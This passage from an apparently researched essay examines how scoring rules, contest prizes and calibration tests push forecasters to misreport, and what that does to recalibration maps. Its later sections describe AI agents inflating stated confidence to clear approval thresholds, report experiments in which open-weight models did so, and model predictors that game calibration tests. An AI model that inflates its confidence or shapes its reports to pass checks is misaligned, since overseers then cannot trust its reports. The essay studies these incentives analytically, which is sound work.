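These sequences assume that the user estimates each slope exactly from the latest round, and that the forecaster offsets it in full and never learns from the outcomes. The last assumption is the least plausible when the employer scores the corrected report, because the forecaster could then improve her score by letting the correction produce 92%. If she does so in the second round, when the slope in use is 3, she will report 69% for those events, and refitting will leave the slope at 3. Training a language model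 on the score of its corrected confidence should stop the sequence for the same reason. A forecaster who is attached to her own number for some other reason, such as reputation, lacks this incentive to stop.

### Group members scored on their own forecasts

Group forecasts usually go through an extremizing map because averaging leaves the probabilities too close to 50%. The best-documented case is the Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited thousands of volunteers for a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by US intelligence from 2011 to 2015. The team made its official forecasts by combining the volunteers' answers and extremizing the result, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019).

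The project scored its members on their raw forecasts, without this correction. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, say it gave every forecaster the goal of minimizing her own average Brier score. Forecasters who answered enough questions received $150 in the first year and $250 in the second, regardless of accuracy. They competed for status on leaderboards that showed the Brier scores of the top 10%, and those in teams also saw a team score, the median of the members' scores. Although the project would later extremize the group's average, this gave a member who wanted a good score no reason to lower her 80%.

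*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the project's formula as the straight line in log odds with an intercept of 0. The team refitted the slope before each season on data from all earlier seasons. For the fourth season the slope was 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for teams of elite forecasters, so an average of 70% became 78% or 75%. Repeated refitting drives the spiral in the table above only if members want to offset the correction, and their scores gave them no reason to. A slope that rose from season to season would have been a warning sign of the spiral.

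The project also ran prediction markets, where members traded contracts that paid $100 in play money if an event happened and nothing otherwise. Traders had no more reason to anticipate a correction than members who stated probabilities did, because extremizing the market price afterwards doesn't change what a contract pays.

Members could have learned that a correction existed. Mary Pat Campbell, an actuary who joined for the fourth season, wrote about the project in Forecasting & Futurism (2015) and quoted a May 2014 post from the project's blog. The post mentioned a statistical model that "adjusts for systematic bias in forecasters' judgments" and said that it beat the plain average. Campbell thought that how the project would score her was one of the most important things to learn on joining.

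Zarncke (2015), another member, similarly recalled in *Summary of my participation in the Good Judgment Project* that the preparatory course explained the scoring and advised people to choose questions where they had an edge, forecast early, update often and review their mistakes. Neither Zarncke nor Campbell described any instruction about extremizing, although Campbell could not share every detail of the season.

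Members did think about how to exploit the scores. Zarncke planned to pick questions with reliable outcomes. Another participant replied that anyone who skipped a question received the group's median score for it, so it was better to choose questions where one expected to beat the median. These are only anecdotes, but they suggest that members paid attention to the rule that determined their rank, which didn't involve the extremized forecast.

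Ranking can distort raw reports in a different way. The project invited the top 2% in each condition to become "superforecasters" and paid for their travel to workshops. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of two forecasters who believe 80% and 90% and compete for a single prize on one event. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports anything above 90%, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. The prize therefore gives her a reason to report 95%, for example, even though that would worsen her expected Brier score from 0.160 to about 0.183.

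This pressure pushes reports toward the ends of the scale, whereas offsetting an extremizing map would pull them toward the middle. It weakens as the number of questions grows. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a perfect forecaster of numerical quantities competing against 30 others on five questions. Distorting two forecasts raised the forecaster's chance of finishing in the top three from 13.5% to 17.3%. With more than about ten questions, they found much less incentive to distort any one forecast. The Good Judgment Project scored its members on 85 to 147 questions a season, so the incentive was probably weak for anyone who answered many of them.

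Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Lichtendahl and others that, in a common model of shared and private information, the plain average of strategically exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than the plain average of honest ones. The exaggeration already partly extremizes the average, so a user who then applies a slope learned from honest forecasters will make the group forecast too extreme. Witkowski and colleagues prefer to reward honesty and leave the choice of aggregation method open. They note that extremized averages like those used in the tournament consistently outperform plain averages in practice.

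### What current platforms reward

Metaculus also scores members on their own predictions, and its *Scores FAQ* shows that exaggerating lowers a member's expected score. In its example, a forecaster believes an event is 80% likely. Her score is based on the logarithm of the probability, and higher is better. She can expect 28 points if she reports 80%, 24 if she reports 70%, 21 if she reports 90% and −34 if she reports 99%. The FAQ advises members to predict exactly what they believe. That advice would be equally sound if Metaculus extremized the group forecast, because members are scored on their own reports.

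The Metaculus community prediction is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Sevilla tested extremizing on Metaculus forecasts for questions that had already resolved, so members could not have reacted to the extremizing factors.

Metaculus was once reluctant to change how it combined forecasts. Its Relative score compared each member with the median of the other predictions, and Metaculus worried that a better community prediction would lower members' scores. Its newer Peer score compares each member with the other members individually, so Metaculus can change the aggregation method without affecting anyone's score. The Relative score probably didn't encourage pre-compensation, because a member's own report couldn't change the benchmark and her best report was still her belief. But a stronger benchmark would have made participation less rewarding, and Metaculus had seen low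 scores discourage people from entering tournaments.

Even a score of the raw report can fail to be proper, depending on how a platform averages it over time. Sempere and Lawsen found this flaw in Good Judgment Open and other platforms that used the same software. These platforms averaged a forecast's score over the days until the question closed, and a question closed early if the event happened. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening in the first half of the question's life and can't happen later. If it happens, the first-half forecast determines the whole score, but if it doesn't, that forecast counts for only half. The best first-half report is then 75%, and a user who extremizes it with a slope of √3 gets 87%. Metaculus avoids this by counting the days between an early resolution and the planned closing date as zeros in the average.

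The flaw also affects the evidence for extremizing. Sempere and Lawsen prove that such a score can reward a group forecast for being more extreme than the true probability. The Good Judgment Project's score also averaged over the days a question was open, so some of the apparent benefit of extremizing in the tournament may have come from questions that closed early. An expert interviewed by AI Impacts suspected that extremizing's success in the tournament was a fluke. Neither doubt undermines the project's victory, because Sempere and Lawsen estimate that an improper score might have given it an advantage of 10% to 20%, less than its reported lead over the other research teams.

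### Members who want to change the group forecast

Some members care more about the group's forecast than about their own score. For example, a committee member may want the published forecast to match her view, or an employer may pay everyone according to the group forecast's accuracy. In either case, a member's best report depends on what the others report.

Suppose two members believe 60% and 80%, the group forecast is the plain average, and each wants that average as close as possible to her own fixed view. If both are honest, the average is 70%. The first member can bring it down to 60% by reporting 40%. The second then wants to report 120% but can only report 100%, and the first responds by reporting 20%. The average is then 60%, and neither can do better by changing her report. The less confident member gets exactly the average she wants because the more confident one can't report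 above 100%.

With two such members, the average always ends up at the belief closer to 50% when both beliefs are on the same side of 50%, and at 50% when they are on opposite sides. The individual reports look far too confident, while the group forecast is too close to 50%. The second member would also have reported 100% if she had believed 70% or 95%, so nobody can tell from her report how confident she is. Extremizing doesn't help, because the first member offsets it. With a slope of √3, she lowers her report from 20% to 12%, the average falls to 56%, and the corrected group forecast is again 60%.

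The final forecast can miss what members believe even when they all agree. If five people all believe 80% and want the extremized average to be 80%, their reports have to average 69%, which they could achieve by each reporting 69%. But if one of them expects the other four to report 80%, she has to report 25% to bring the average down by herself. If all five reason this way, the average is 25%, and extremizing lowers it to 13%.

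These calculations treat each member's view as fixed, but a member who wants the group forecast to be accurate should allow for what the others know. In the earlier example, two forecasters each report 75% based on separate evidence, and doubling the log odds of their average gives the right answer, 90%. If both instead report 63% so that the corrected forecast is 75%, the group loses the benefit of combining their evidence. A forecaster who understands why the user extremizes the average will see that she shouldn't try to make the group forecast match her own belief.

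Using the median instead of the average removes the reason to exaggerate, even for members who treat their own view as final. Suppose an odd number of people report, and one member's belief is above the median. Raising her report doesn't move the median, and dropping below it can only move the group forecast away from her view, so she gains nothing by misreporting. If the user extremizes the median, however, she again has a reason to offset the correction. Her best report for a belief of 80% is 69%, just as when her employer scores her corrected report. If everyone offsets the correction this way, the corrected group forecast is the median of their beliefs.

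## Choosing a score that does not reward misreporting

A user who fits a recalibration map to past forecasts assumes that the forecaster reported what she believed. Scoring her raw reports with a strictly proper rule gives her a reason to do so. But employers and platforms also judge forecasters by their calibration, their rank or their record on dramatic events, and each of these can lead her to misreport before anyone applies a correction. A map fitted to misreported forecasts then distorts the forecasts it corrects.

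### Calibration as a score

Seidenfeld warned that judging forecasters by their calibration over a short run tempts them to hedge. Suppose a forecaster in a two-candidate election gives one candidate an 80% chance of winning and the other 20%. If she reports those numbers, she uses each for only one event, so the observed frequency for each is either 0% or 100%. The average gap between report and frequency is 20 points if the favorite wins and 80 points if the favorite loses. If she reports 50% for both, exactly one of the two events must happen, so her calibration is perfect even though her reports no longer reflect anything she knew about the race.

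Expected calibration error (ECE), the most common measure of calibration, can reward misreporting even over a long record. It groups forecasts by the number reported and averages the absolute gap between each number and how often the events happened. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) considers events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest forecaster almost never repeats a number, so each of her forecasts forms its own group, in which the event happened either 0% or 100% of the time. Every gap is therefore at least 1/3, and her ECE averages about 0.48 however long the record. A forecaster who always says 50% has one large group, and her ECE averages only about 0.04 over 100 forecasts. Always saying 55%, which is miscalibrated, still gives only about 0.06. The Brier score is lower, and so better, for the honest forecaster,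 at 0.241 against 0.250 for the one who always says 50%.

Evaluators usually group nearby reports into bins, such as 30–40%, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With ten equal bins, the honest forecaster's error over 100 forecasts falls to about 0.08, still twice that of the forecaster who always says 50%. Chance adds error in every bin, so a forecaster can lower her total by using fewer bins. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, found that binned errors could rank the same image classifiers in one order with 5 bins and the opposite order with 2,000.

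Scoring by binned error can distort reports even if nobody intends it. A developer who keeps whichever version of a model has the lowest binned error may choose versions that state coarser confidences. A recalibration map fitted to those confidences might change them very little, because they are already calibrated, and it couldn't restore the lost resolution.

### Calibration measures that reward honesty

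Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, call a measure truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities gets the lowest expected penalty by reporting them. They also define how close a measure comes to this. If OPT is the lowest expected penalty that any way of reporting can achieve, a measure is (α, β)-truthful when, for every possible process behind the events,

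honest forecaster's expected penalty ≤ α × OPT + β

Exact truthfulness means α = 1 and β = 0. A measure that gave every forecaster a penalty of zero would be exactly truthful, so a useful measure must also be complete and sound. It is complete if the average penalty for correct probabilities shrinks toward zero as the record grows, and sound if the average penalty for systematically wrong probabilities does not. The Brier score is exactly truthful but not complete, because an honest forecast of 50% for a fair coin flip always receives a penalty of 0.25, however long the record.

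Most calibration measures can reward misreporting when the forecaster sees each outcome before making her next forecast. Haghtalab and colleagues use repeated blocks of three events: a coin flip, an event that can't happen and an event that is certain. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%, but her calibration is rarely perfect because the coin rarely comes up heads exactly half the time. A strategic forecaster also says 50% for the flip, but after heads she says 50% for the impossible event, and after tails she says 50% for the certain one. Exactly half of her 50% events then happen, so her calibration is perfect and a user who fits a recalibration map to her record will find nothing to correct. Yet her average Brier score is 0.167, twice as bad as the honest forecaster's 0.083.

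To make this trick less useful, Haghtalab and colleagues propose the subsampled smooth calibration error. Smoothing counts nearby reports together, so 50% and 51% are not treated as unrelated. Subsampling includes each event with probability one half and averages the error over all possible samples. The strategic forecaster can no longer rely on her false 50% to cancel the error from the coin flip, because half the time only one of the two events is in the sample. In the three-event example, her expected penalty equals the honest forecaster's.

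In general, though, this measure is truthful only up to a constant factor: an honest forecaster's penalty is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest achievable penalty, so a forecaster may still gain by misreporting. Qiao and Zhao (2025) argue in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* that a low error also doesn't protect people who act on the forecasts. They want a measure that limits how much worse these people can do than if they always acted on the base rate. An earlier measure with this guarantee, U-calibration, rewards forecasters for exaggerating their uncertainty. Qiao and Zhao's alternative gives the guarantee and is truthful up to a constant factor when events are independent. They also prove that no complete measure can give the guarantee and stay close to truthful for every sequence of events, although the conflict largely disappears if the true probabilities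 vary slightly at random.

Exact truthfulness is possible when the forecaster makes all her forecasts before seeing any outcomes and the events are independent. Hartline and colleagues achieve it with the averaged two-bin calibration error:

1. Pick a cutoff at random between 0 and 1, and divide the forecasts into those below it and the rest.
2. In each bin, add up the differences between forecast and outcome, and square the total.
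3. Add the two squares and divide by the square of the number of forecasts.
4. Average the result over all possible cutoffs.

The important change is what they leave out. If she is honest, the squared total in a bin reflects only chance, and on average it equals the sum of p(1 − p) over the events in the bin. A standard binned error with squared gaps divides this sum by the number of events in the bin, so a small bin adds about as much noise as a large one and a forecaster gains by merging them. Without that division, the noise adds up to the same amount however she groups her reports. For T forecasts,

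expected error = error measured against the true probabilities + (1/T²) × sum of p(1 − p)

Her reports affect only the first term, which honesty reduces to zero.

The incentive to report honestly is weak, however. For 100 events with true probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3, the expected error is 0.0024 for an honest forecaster and 0.0025 for one who always says 50%, while chance typically moves either result by about 0.003. The measure no longer rewards a forecaster for hiding what she knows, but it gives her little reason to learn more. The proof also assumes that outcomes are independent, which is false for local elections that share a national swing.

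When a score measures a model's confidence in its top answer, the model can lower its expected error by choosing a less likely answer. Suppose three answers have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. An honest model picks the likeliest one, states 50% and has an expected squared error of 0.25. If it puts the least likely answer on top with 34%, its expected error falls to 0.18, because it is more predictably wrong. Lu and colleagues restore the incentive to be truthful by adding a small penalty for wrong answers. On a single question, the expected error plus penalty is then 0.75 for the honest model and 0.98 for the other.

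*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proves that no complete and sound calibration measure can be exactly truthful when outcomes arrive one at a time. In its simplest example, a forecaster faces 20 coin flips and then 20 events that are certain to happen. If all 20 flips come up tails, an honest forecaster will have given a 50% chance of heads 20 times without seeing one. If she then says 50% for the certain events too, her record will look perfectly calibrated, because 20 of the 40 events she gave a 50% chance will have happened. A measure that can tell calibrated records from miscalibrated ones will therefore give her a lower error for misreporting than for honesty.

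She will rarely get the chance, since 20 tails in a row happens about once in a million attempts. Gokul and colleagues also construct measures that are almost exactly truthful over long records. They subtract an allowance for sampling error from the smooth calibration error, count any negative result as zero, and add a small multiple of the Brier score. An honest forecaster's error almost always stays within the allowance, so she has almost nothing to gain from repairing her record. But the allowance also hides real miscalibration. It can be set to 1 divided by the fourth root of the number of forecasts, which is ten percentage points for a record of 10,000.

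Someone collecting data for a recalibration map can avoid most of these difficulties by rewarding the forecaster with the Brier score or log loss and using calibration measures only for diagnosis. A truthful calibration measure is still useful for checking the map. Isotonic regression, for example, merges neighboring reports, which can lower ordinary ECE just by reducing the number of groups. Lu and colleagues show that replacing each report with the true frequency of its events never raises the expected value of a truthful measure, so a clear increase after applying the map to new data suggests that the map is wrong.

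### Prizes for the best forecaster

Even a strictly proper score stops rewarding honesty if only the top scorer wins a prize. For example, a contestant who believes an event is 80% likely does better to report 95% if a rival reports 90%. More extreme reports lower a contestant's expected score but make it more variable, which helps someone who is behind and needs a lucky result.

Witkowski and colleagues cite Andrew Landgraf, who won the 2017 basketball forecasting contest on Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions. He modeled the games and his rivals' likely submissions, then searched for the submission with the best chance of a top-five finish. Sempere and Lawsen simulated contests with ten yes-or-no questions. The skilled forecasters who took whichever of their forecasts was closest to 50% and changed it at random to 0% or 100% reached the top five most often. Equally skilled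 forecasters who reported honestly reached it least often, behind even the unskilled ones.

A forecaster who is far ahead has the opposite incentive. Suppose she correctly gives each of 12 independent events a 70% chance, while her rivals know nothing and say 50% every time. If she reports 70%, she gets the best Brier score when at least eight events happen, which has a 72% chance. If she reports 60% instead, her expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.22, but she needs only seven events to happen, so her chance of winning rises to 88%.

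Adding questions does not always make contestants honest, although people often say it does. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proves this with a case where one forecaster knows the true probabilities and her rivals, who have no information, report 50%. However many questions there are, she does better to report halfway between her belief and 50% than to report anything close to her belief. The gain may be small, though. With 32 events at 90%, an honest leader loses less than 0.1% of the time, so she may not bother to hedge. The paper also shows that two contestants will be roughly honest if both think they can win and are sufficiently unsure of what the other will report.

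Both kinds of misreporting produce a map that distorts honest forecasts. If a user fits a map to the leader's reports of 60% for events that happen 70% of the time, the slope is about 2.1. When she honestly reports 70% outside the contest, the map raises it to 85%. A contestant who says 95% for events that happen 80% of the time produces a slope of about 0.47, which later lowers her honest 80% to 66%.

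Organizers can make honesty optimal by awarding the prize by lottery. Some randomness is unavoidable. Without it, some changes in a contestant's report would never affect whether she wins, because she can report infinitely many probabilities but there are only a limited number of possible winners. Witkowski and colleagues call their lottery the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism, or ELF. With two contestants and one event, each contestant's chance of winning is 50% plus half the difference between her score and her rival's, where the score is 1 minus the Brier score. The contestant who believes the event is 80% likely, and whose rival reports 90%, expects to win 50.5% of the time if she reports 80% and 49.4% if she reports 95%.

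The outcome of this lottery depends mostly on luck. For contests with many events, Witkowski and colleagues propose a version called I-ELF, which holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The chance that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches 1 as the number of events grows. I-ELF guarantees honesty only if contestants believe that learning about one event would tell them nothing about the others. Sempere and Lawsen add that when the chances of winning a lottery are nearly equal, people have little reason to work hard on their forecasts. If contestants care more about being known as the best than about the money, publishing a ranking brings back the incentive to exaggerate.

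### Scores that give some outcomes more weight

The flawed average on Good Judgment Open and similar platforms, known as the participation-weighted Brier score, gives early forecasts more weight if the event happens and closes the question than if it doesn't. The best report shifts accordingly:

odds of best report = odds of belief × (weight if the event happens / weight if it does not)

Sempere and Lawsen consider a question that will run for a year unless an event with a 10% chance happens in the first two weeks. Forecasts made in those two weeks get full weight if the event happens and a weight of 2/52 if it doesn't, a ratio of 26. This weighting turns odds of 1 to 9 into 26 to 9, so a forecaster who believes 10% gets the best expected score by reporting 74%.

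This adds a constant to every report on the log-odds scale, which a recalibration map's intercept could remove if the weights were the same for every question. On a question where the ratio of the weights is 2, a report of 74% means a belief of 59%. A user who pools questions with different ratios can't tell which belief a report of 74% reflects.

Sempere and Lawsen also calculate how much the flaw can favor extremized forecasts. In their example, an event has a 25% chance of happening each day until a deadline, and the honest forecast falls from 68% to zero as the days pass without it. They compare it with an extremized series that starts at 75% and stays more extreme until it reaches zero. The extremized forecasts score 0.182 and the honest ones 0.193, where lower is better. When each day's forecast is weighted by the question's planned length instead, the honest forecasts score better,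 at 0.154 compared with 0.160.

Forecasters can respond to a scoring formula without understanding it. On a Good Judgment Open question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021, the consensus started too high, as the flawed score encourages. One question is weak evidence. Sempere and Lawsen doubt that anyone did this deliberately, but people may learn from their scores or copy those who rank highly. The Good Judgment team knew about the flaw during the original tournament and reported it to the sponsor, but other participants voted against correcting it.

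If an evaluator scores forecasts only when a dramatic event happened, the best report for a yes-or-no question is always 100%. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes how this affects public judgments of experts. After the 2008 financial crisis, the press celebrated economists who had predicted it but paid less attention to their other forecasts. After the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter because they hadn't warned the public, although the supreme court later acquitted them.

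Lerch and colleagues simulated a quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that a skilled forecaster can partly predict. The table gives the mean squared error of three forecasters, first over all outcomes and then over only the highest 5%.

| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% only |
|---|---|---|
| Uses all the predictable information | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always predicts the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
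| Uses the information, then adds 2.5 | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The forecaster who deliberately adds 2.5 scores by far the worst overall but the best on the cases that attract attention. The same thing happened when the forecasters gave full probability distributions. A company that checks an AI system's stated confidence only after a failure selects cases in a similar way, and a recalibration map fitted to those cases would push every confidence toward zero.

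Evaluators who care most about extremes can still use a proper score. Lerch and colleagues recommend treating a forecast of a quantity as a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether rainfall will exceed 50 or 100 millimeters, and giving more weight to the high thresholds. The score includes every question, whatever its answer, so the weight doesn't depend on the outcome. In the simulation, the skilled forecaster ranked first again with this score. Users can also safely select cases by the forecast itself, for example by checking how often events happened when their forecast probability was 90% or more.

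### Which records can support a map

A map fitted to distorted reports will correct future reports made under the same score if the distortion is stable and hasn't made the reports bunch together. It will fail if the scoring changes or if the user applies it elsewhere.

| What the forecaster was rewarded for | Can the record supply a map? |
|---|---|
| Brier score or log loss of every raw report, with weights fixed in advance | Yes. |
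| Ordinary calibration error, binned or not | No. Her reports may have lost resolution. |
| Averaged two-bin calibration error | Yes, if the events were independent and she made all her forecasts before seeing outcomes. It gives little reward for resolution. |
| Subsampled smooth calibration error | With caution. Some incentive to misreport may remain. |
| A prize for the top scorer | Not with few questions or a runaway leader. It is safer with many questions and a close contest. |
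| A prize awarded through ELF or I-ELF | Yes, but I-ELF also requires unrelated events. |
| Participation-weighted Brier score | Only for questions that could not close early. |
| Performance on extreme outcomes only | No. The user needs the cases where nothing happened as well. |

Changing the score afterwards doesn't change the incentives under which old forecasts were made. A user can calculate Brier scores for contest forecasts, but the contestants chose those forecasts to win the contest. If the record is unsuitable, the user needs new forecasts, and should tell the forecaster before she starts that her reward will depend on a proper score of her raw reports.

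## Checking whether the forecaster gains from the decision

A proper score of the raw report rewards honesty only if the forecaster cares about nothing else that depends on the report. Suppose a contractor believes she has a 75% chance of finishing on time, but a client will hire her only if she reports at least 80%. Reporting 80% worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.0025 and wins her the job, which is probably worth far more to her.

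The client's 80% is an approval threshold, the confidence above which a user accepts an answer or lets a system act. If an AI agent may act alone only when it states enough confidence, and its training rewarded it for acting alone, it is in the same position as the contractor. The user should find out what the forecaster gains from the decision before fitting a recalibration map to such reports, because only some of the resulting distortion can be corrected afterwards.

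### How a stake in approval moves the report

Lovén and colleagues write the payoff of an agent that states its confidence before acting as

payoff = accuracy weight × score + autonomy weight × chance of approval × task reward

or, in symbols, w_C × S(r, p) + w_A × q(r) × R. The agent believes that its action will succeed with probability p and reports r. S is the expected score, with its sign reversed so that higher is better. The user approves a report of r with probability q(r), and the agent then receives the task reward R. It receives the score whether or not the user approves.

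With the Brier score, the part of the payoff that depends on the report is

−w_C × (r − p)² + w_A × q(r) × R

At the best report, a small further increase gains as much from approval as it loses in accuracy. Setting the derivative to zero gives

r = p + (w_A / 2w_C) × R × q′(r)

where q′ is the slope of the approval curve. An honest report is therefore no longer optimal wherever a higher report makes approval more likely. The penalty for a very small exaggeration is close to zero because it is squared, while the gain in approval is proportional to the exaggeration.

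Suppose the weight ratio w_A/w_C is 0.04 and the task reward is 1, so the exaggeration is 0.02 times the slope. If the chance of approval equals the report, the slope is 1 and reports are two percentage points too high. If the chance of approval rises linearly from 0 to 1 between reports of 70% and 90%, the slope is 5, and an agent that believes 75% reports 85%. Under the log loss, the exaggeration from a small stake is also proportional to p(1 − p), so it is largest for beliefs near 50%.

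If an agent consistently exaggerates by two percentage points, a user can correct its reports by subtracting two points. Different beliefs still lead to different reports, except above 98%, where the agent always reports 100%. This correction works only while the stakes stay the same, because doubling the task reward also doubles the exaggeration.

### A threshold of 80%

Many users approve everything above a threshold and nothing below it. The forecaster then has two sensible options, an honest report or one that just passes. She exaggerates if approval is worth more than the accuracy she gives up:

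w_A × R > w_C × (threshold − p)²

With a weight ratio of 0.04 and a task reward of 1, a forecaster gains by raising her report to the threshold whenever her belief is within 20 percentage points below it. Suppose the threshold is 80% and beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Forecasters who believe the chance of success is between 60% and 80% report 80%, and the rest report honestly. Tasks reported at exactly 80% then succeed about 70% of the time. The user approves 40% of tasks instead of 20%, and the success rate of approved tasks falls from 90% to 80%.

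A user with enough past outcomes will notice the gap and correct 80% to 70%. That correction is accurate for the old reports, but if the user now applies the threshold to corrected reports, a report of 80% no longer passes, so forecasters have to report a higher number. Forecasters whose own probability is up to 20 points below the passing report will find it worth making, whatever that report is, so on average it will be ten points too high. Reports can therefore settle at 90%, which is corrected to 80% and passes, with everyone whose probability is between 70% and 90% reporting 90%.

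Nobody reports probabilities between 70% and 90%, so the user has no data on them. If the map fills the gap with a straight line, it corrects 85% to 77.5%, which fails. A forecaster who believes 85% then has to exaggerate like everyone else.

The corrected number is right on average again, but the user can't tell a 70% case from a 90% case, and half of the cases behind this report fall short of the 80% the user wanted. Refitting can't undo this bunching, because the only remaining information about these cases lies outside the report.

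Lovén and colleagues work out the best rule for a user who knows the forecaster's payoff and can commit to a rule. Under the Brier score, the user should approve a task only if the raw report reaches a threshold set √(w_A × R / w_C) above the user's real requirement. In this example, the requirement is 80% and the formula adds 20 percentage points, so the threshold is 100%. Claiming certainty is worthwhile for forecasters who believe the probability is 80% or more, but not for the others, so the user approves exactly the right tasks. However, every approved task comes with the same report of 100%.

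| Rule | Beliefs approved | Success rate of approved tasks | Bunched reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% threshold, if everyone were honest | 80–100% | 90% | None |
| 80% threshold on raw reports | 60–100% | 80% | 60–80% say 80% |
| 80% threshold on corrected reports | 70–100% | 85% | 70–90% say 90% |
| 100% threshold on raw reports | 80–100% | 90% | 80–100% say 100% |

Raising the threshold works only if the stake is modest. With a weight ratio of 0.09, forecasters would claim 100% for anything they believed to be at least 70% likely, and the threshold can't be raised above 100%. The reward must also be the same for every task, since forecasters with more to gain will exaggerate even when their beliefs are further below the threshold.

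Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, finds both correctable exaggeration and bunching in one model. A sender knows a value between 0 and 1 and wants the receiver to think it is higher, but bigger lies carry bigger penalties. In the equilibria he studies, senders with low values exaggerate, but each value still gets its own message, so the receiver can work out the truth. Senders with high values run out of room to exaggerate and bunch at the top. Heavier penalties shrink the bunch but never remove it. Kartik contrasts this with related work on a scale that, unlike the probability scale, has no upper limit, so that every value can have its own message.

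### The trilemma

The payoff above is the basis for what Lovén and colleagues call the behavioral credibility trilemma. They prove that an agent can't have all three of these properties:

- **Helpfulness:** it always chooses the action with the highest task reward.
- **Calibration:** on every task, its report equals the chance that its action succeeds.
- **Autonomy:** the user approves all its actions.

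The proof has three assumptions: the agent knows its chance of success and the user doesn't, the score is strictly proper, and on some share of tasks even the best action has a chance of success below the approval threshold. On one of those tasks, a helpful agent chooses the best action, and if it is also calibrated, it reports its true chance of success. Because that chance is below the threshold, the user will probably refuse.

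This argument leaves out incentives, and on its own it shows little more than that a user with standards must sometimes refuse an honest agent. Incentives affect which property the agent gives up. With a sharp threshold, it can keep any two. It can report honestly and accept refusals, or exaggerate and act alone. If every task has a safe enough alternative, it can also choose that and report honestly. For example, a coding agent that gives a redesign a 65% chance of success might instead make a small patch with a 90% chance. Its reports would be perfectly calibrated, but the user would not get the redesign they wanted.

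The theorem depends on a strict definition of calibration. Under the usual definition, which applies to batches of forecasts, an agent can have all three properties by giving every task the same number. If its chances of success are spread evenly from 70% to 100%, it can report 85% each time, pass any calibration check and clear an 80% threshold on every task. Lovén and colleagues therefore compared the stated confidence of the open-weight models in their experiments with the true success rate on each task. The models inflated their confidence, as predicted.

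Even exaggeration that does show up in calibration takes time to detect, because the number of outcomes needed grows with the inverse square of its size. By their bound, about 600 tasks with the same report are enough to detect a gap of ten points with a 5% chance of error in either direction, but a gap of two points may take about 15,000.

### What a calibration test lets through

*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* works out which forecasts can pass a calibration test when an expert knows the true probabilities and has a stake in the decision. In the long run, she can pass by merging some of her honest forecasts and reporting the average of each merged group, but not by claiming to know more than she does. In the paper's example, tomorrow's weather is the same as today's with probability 80%, so honest forecasts of rain are 80% after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. Forecasts of 60%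 and 40% can also pass, but forecasts of 100% and 0% fail. If the expert says 60% on two-thirds of the 80% days and one-third of the 20% days, it rains on 60% of those days.

A financial platform might want to blur its forecasts because uncertain users spend longer on its site. In another of the paper's examples, the true probabilities are 5% and 95%, and the platform does best by announcing 15% and 85%. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so a recalibration map fitted to them would leave them unchanged, but their average Brier score is 0.128 instead of 0.048.

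If the forecasters in the threshold example have this freedom, want only approval, and face only a calibration test, they can report 80% for every belief from 60% to 100%. The average belief in that group is 80%, so they pass the test and win approval for 40% of tasks. The user approves the same tasks as when forecasters exaggerated to clear the raw threshold, but now the calibration record shows no problem.

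The result assumes that the listener takes the forecasts at face value as long as the expert keeps passing the calibration test, and that the expert is heavily penalized for failing. Looking at results instead of calibration may not help the listener. If the listener gradually drops whichever actions have earned less, the expert can guarantee herself at least as much as under the calibration test, and sometimes more.

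Real tests also have to tolerate some error, and an expert can take advantage of that. In *Persuasive Calibration*, Feng and Tang (2025) derive the best predictor for a designer who is allowed a fixed average gap between forecast and frequency. If the designer always wants a yes and the listener says yes once the forecast reaches a threshold, the best predictor gives all the most promising cases a forecast exactly at the threshold, then uses the allowed error to include weaker ones. In the threshold example, an average gap of two points would extend the group down to beliefs of about 52%. The user would approve 48% of tasks instead of 40%, and the approved tasks would succeed 76% of the time.

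For a broader class of designers whose payoff depends only on the forecast, Feng and Tang prove that an optimal predictor can have all its errors at the ends of the scale, with high forecasts too high and low ones too low. They note that neural networks often show the same pattern. Ordinary training could also produce it, so the pattern doesn't establish a motive. They also give an example in which the user does better when the designer is allowed a small calibration error than when calibration must be perfect, so a stricter test isn't always better for the user.

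In *Costly miscalibration*, Guo and Shmaya (2021) replace the test with a penalty that grows with the gap between a platform's claims and the truth. The customer sees the claims but not the algorithm behind them. Suppose one product in four is good, a customer breaks even on a product with a 50% chance of being good, and the platform wants to sell as much as possible. Without a penalty, the platform would praise every product, so customers would ignore its claims and buy nothing. If the penalty is large enough, the platform labels all the good products and an equal number of bad ones 50%, labels the rest 0%, and sells everything labeled 50%. At half the minimum penalty needed for that result, customers buy products labeled 50% only half the time, which keeps the platform from giving that label to more bad products.

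In the platform's best equilibrium, its claims are calibrated, but it makes only two different ones. At the lower cost, another equilibrium is equally good for the platform. It labels the same group 100%, and customers understand that this means 50% and buy. They correct the claim perfectly but still can't tell the good products in the group from the bad ones. The calibrated result also depends on how the model measures the gap, and it doesn't hold for at least one common measure.

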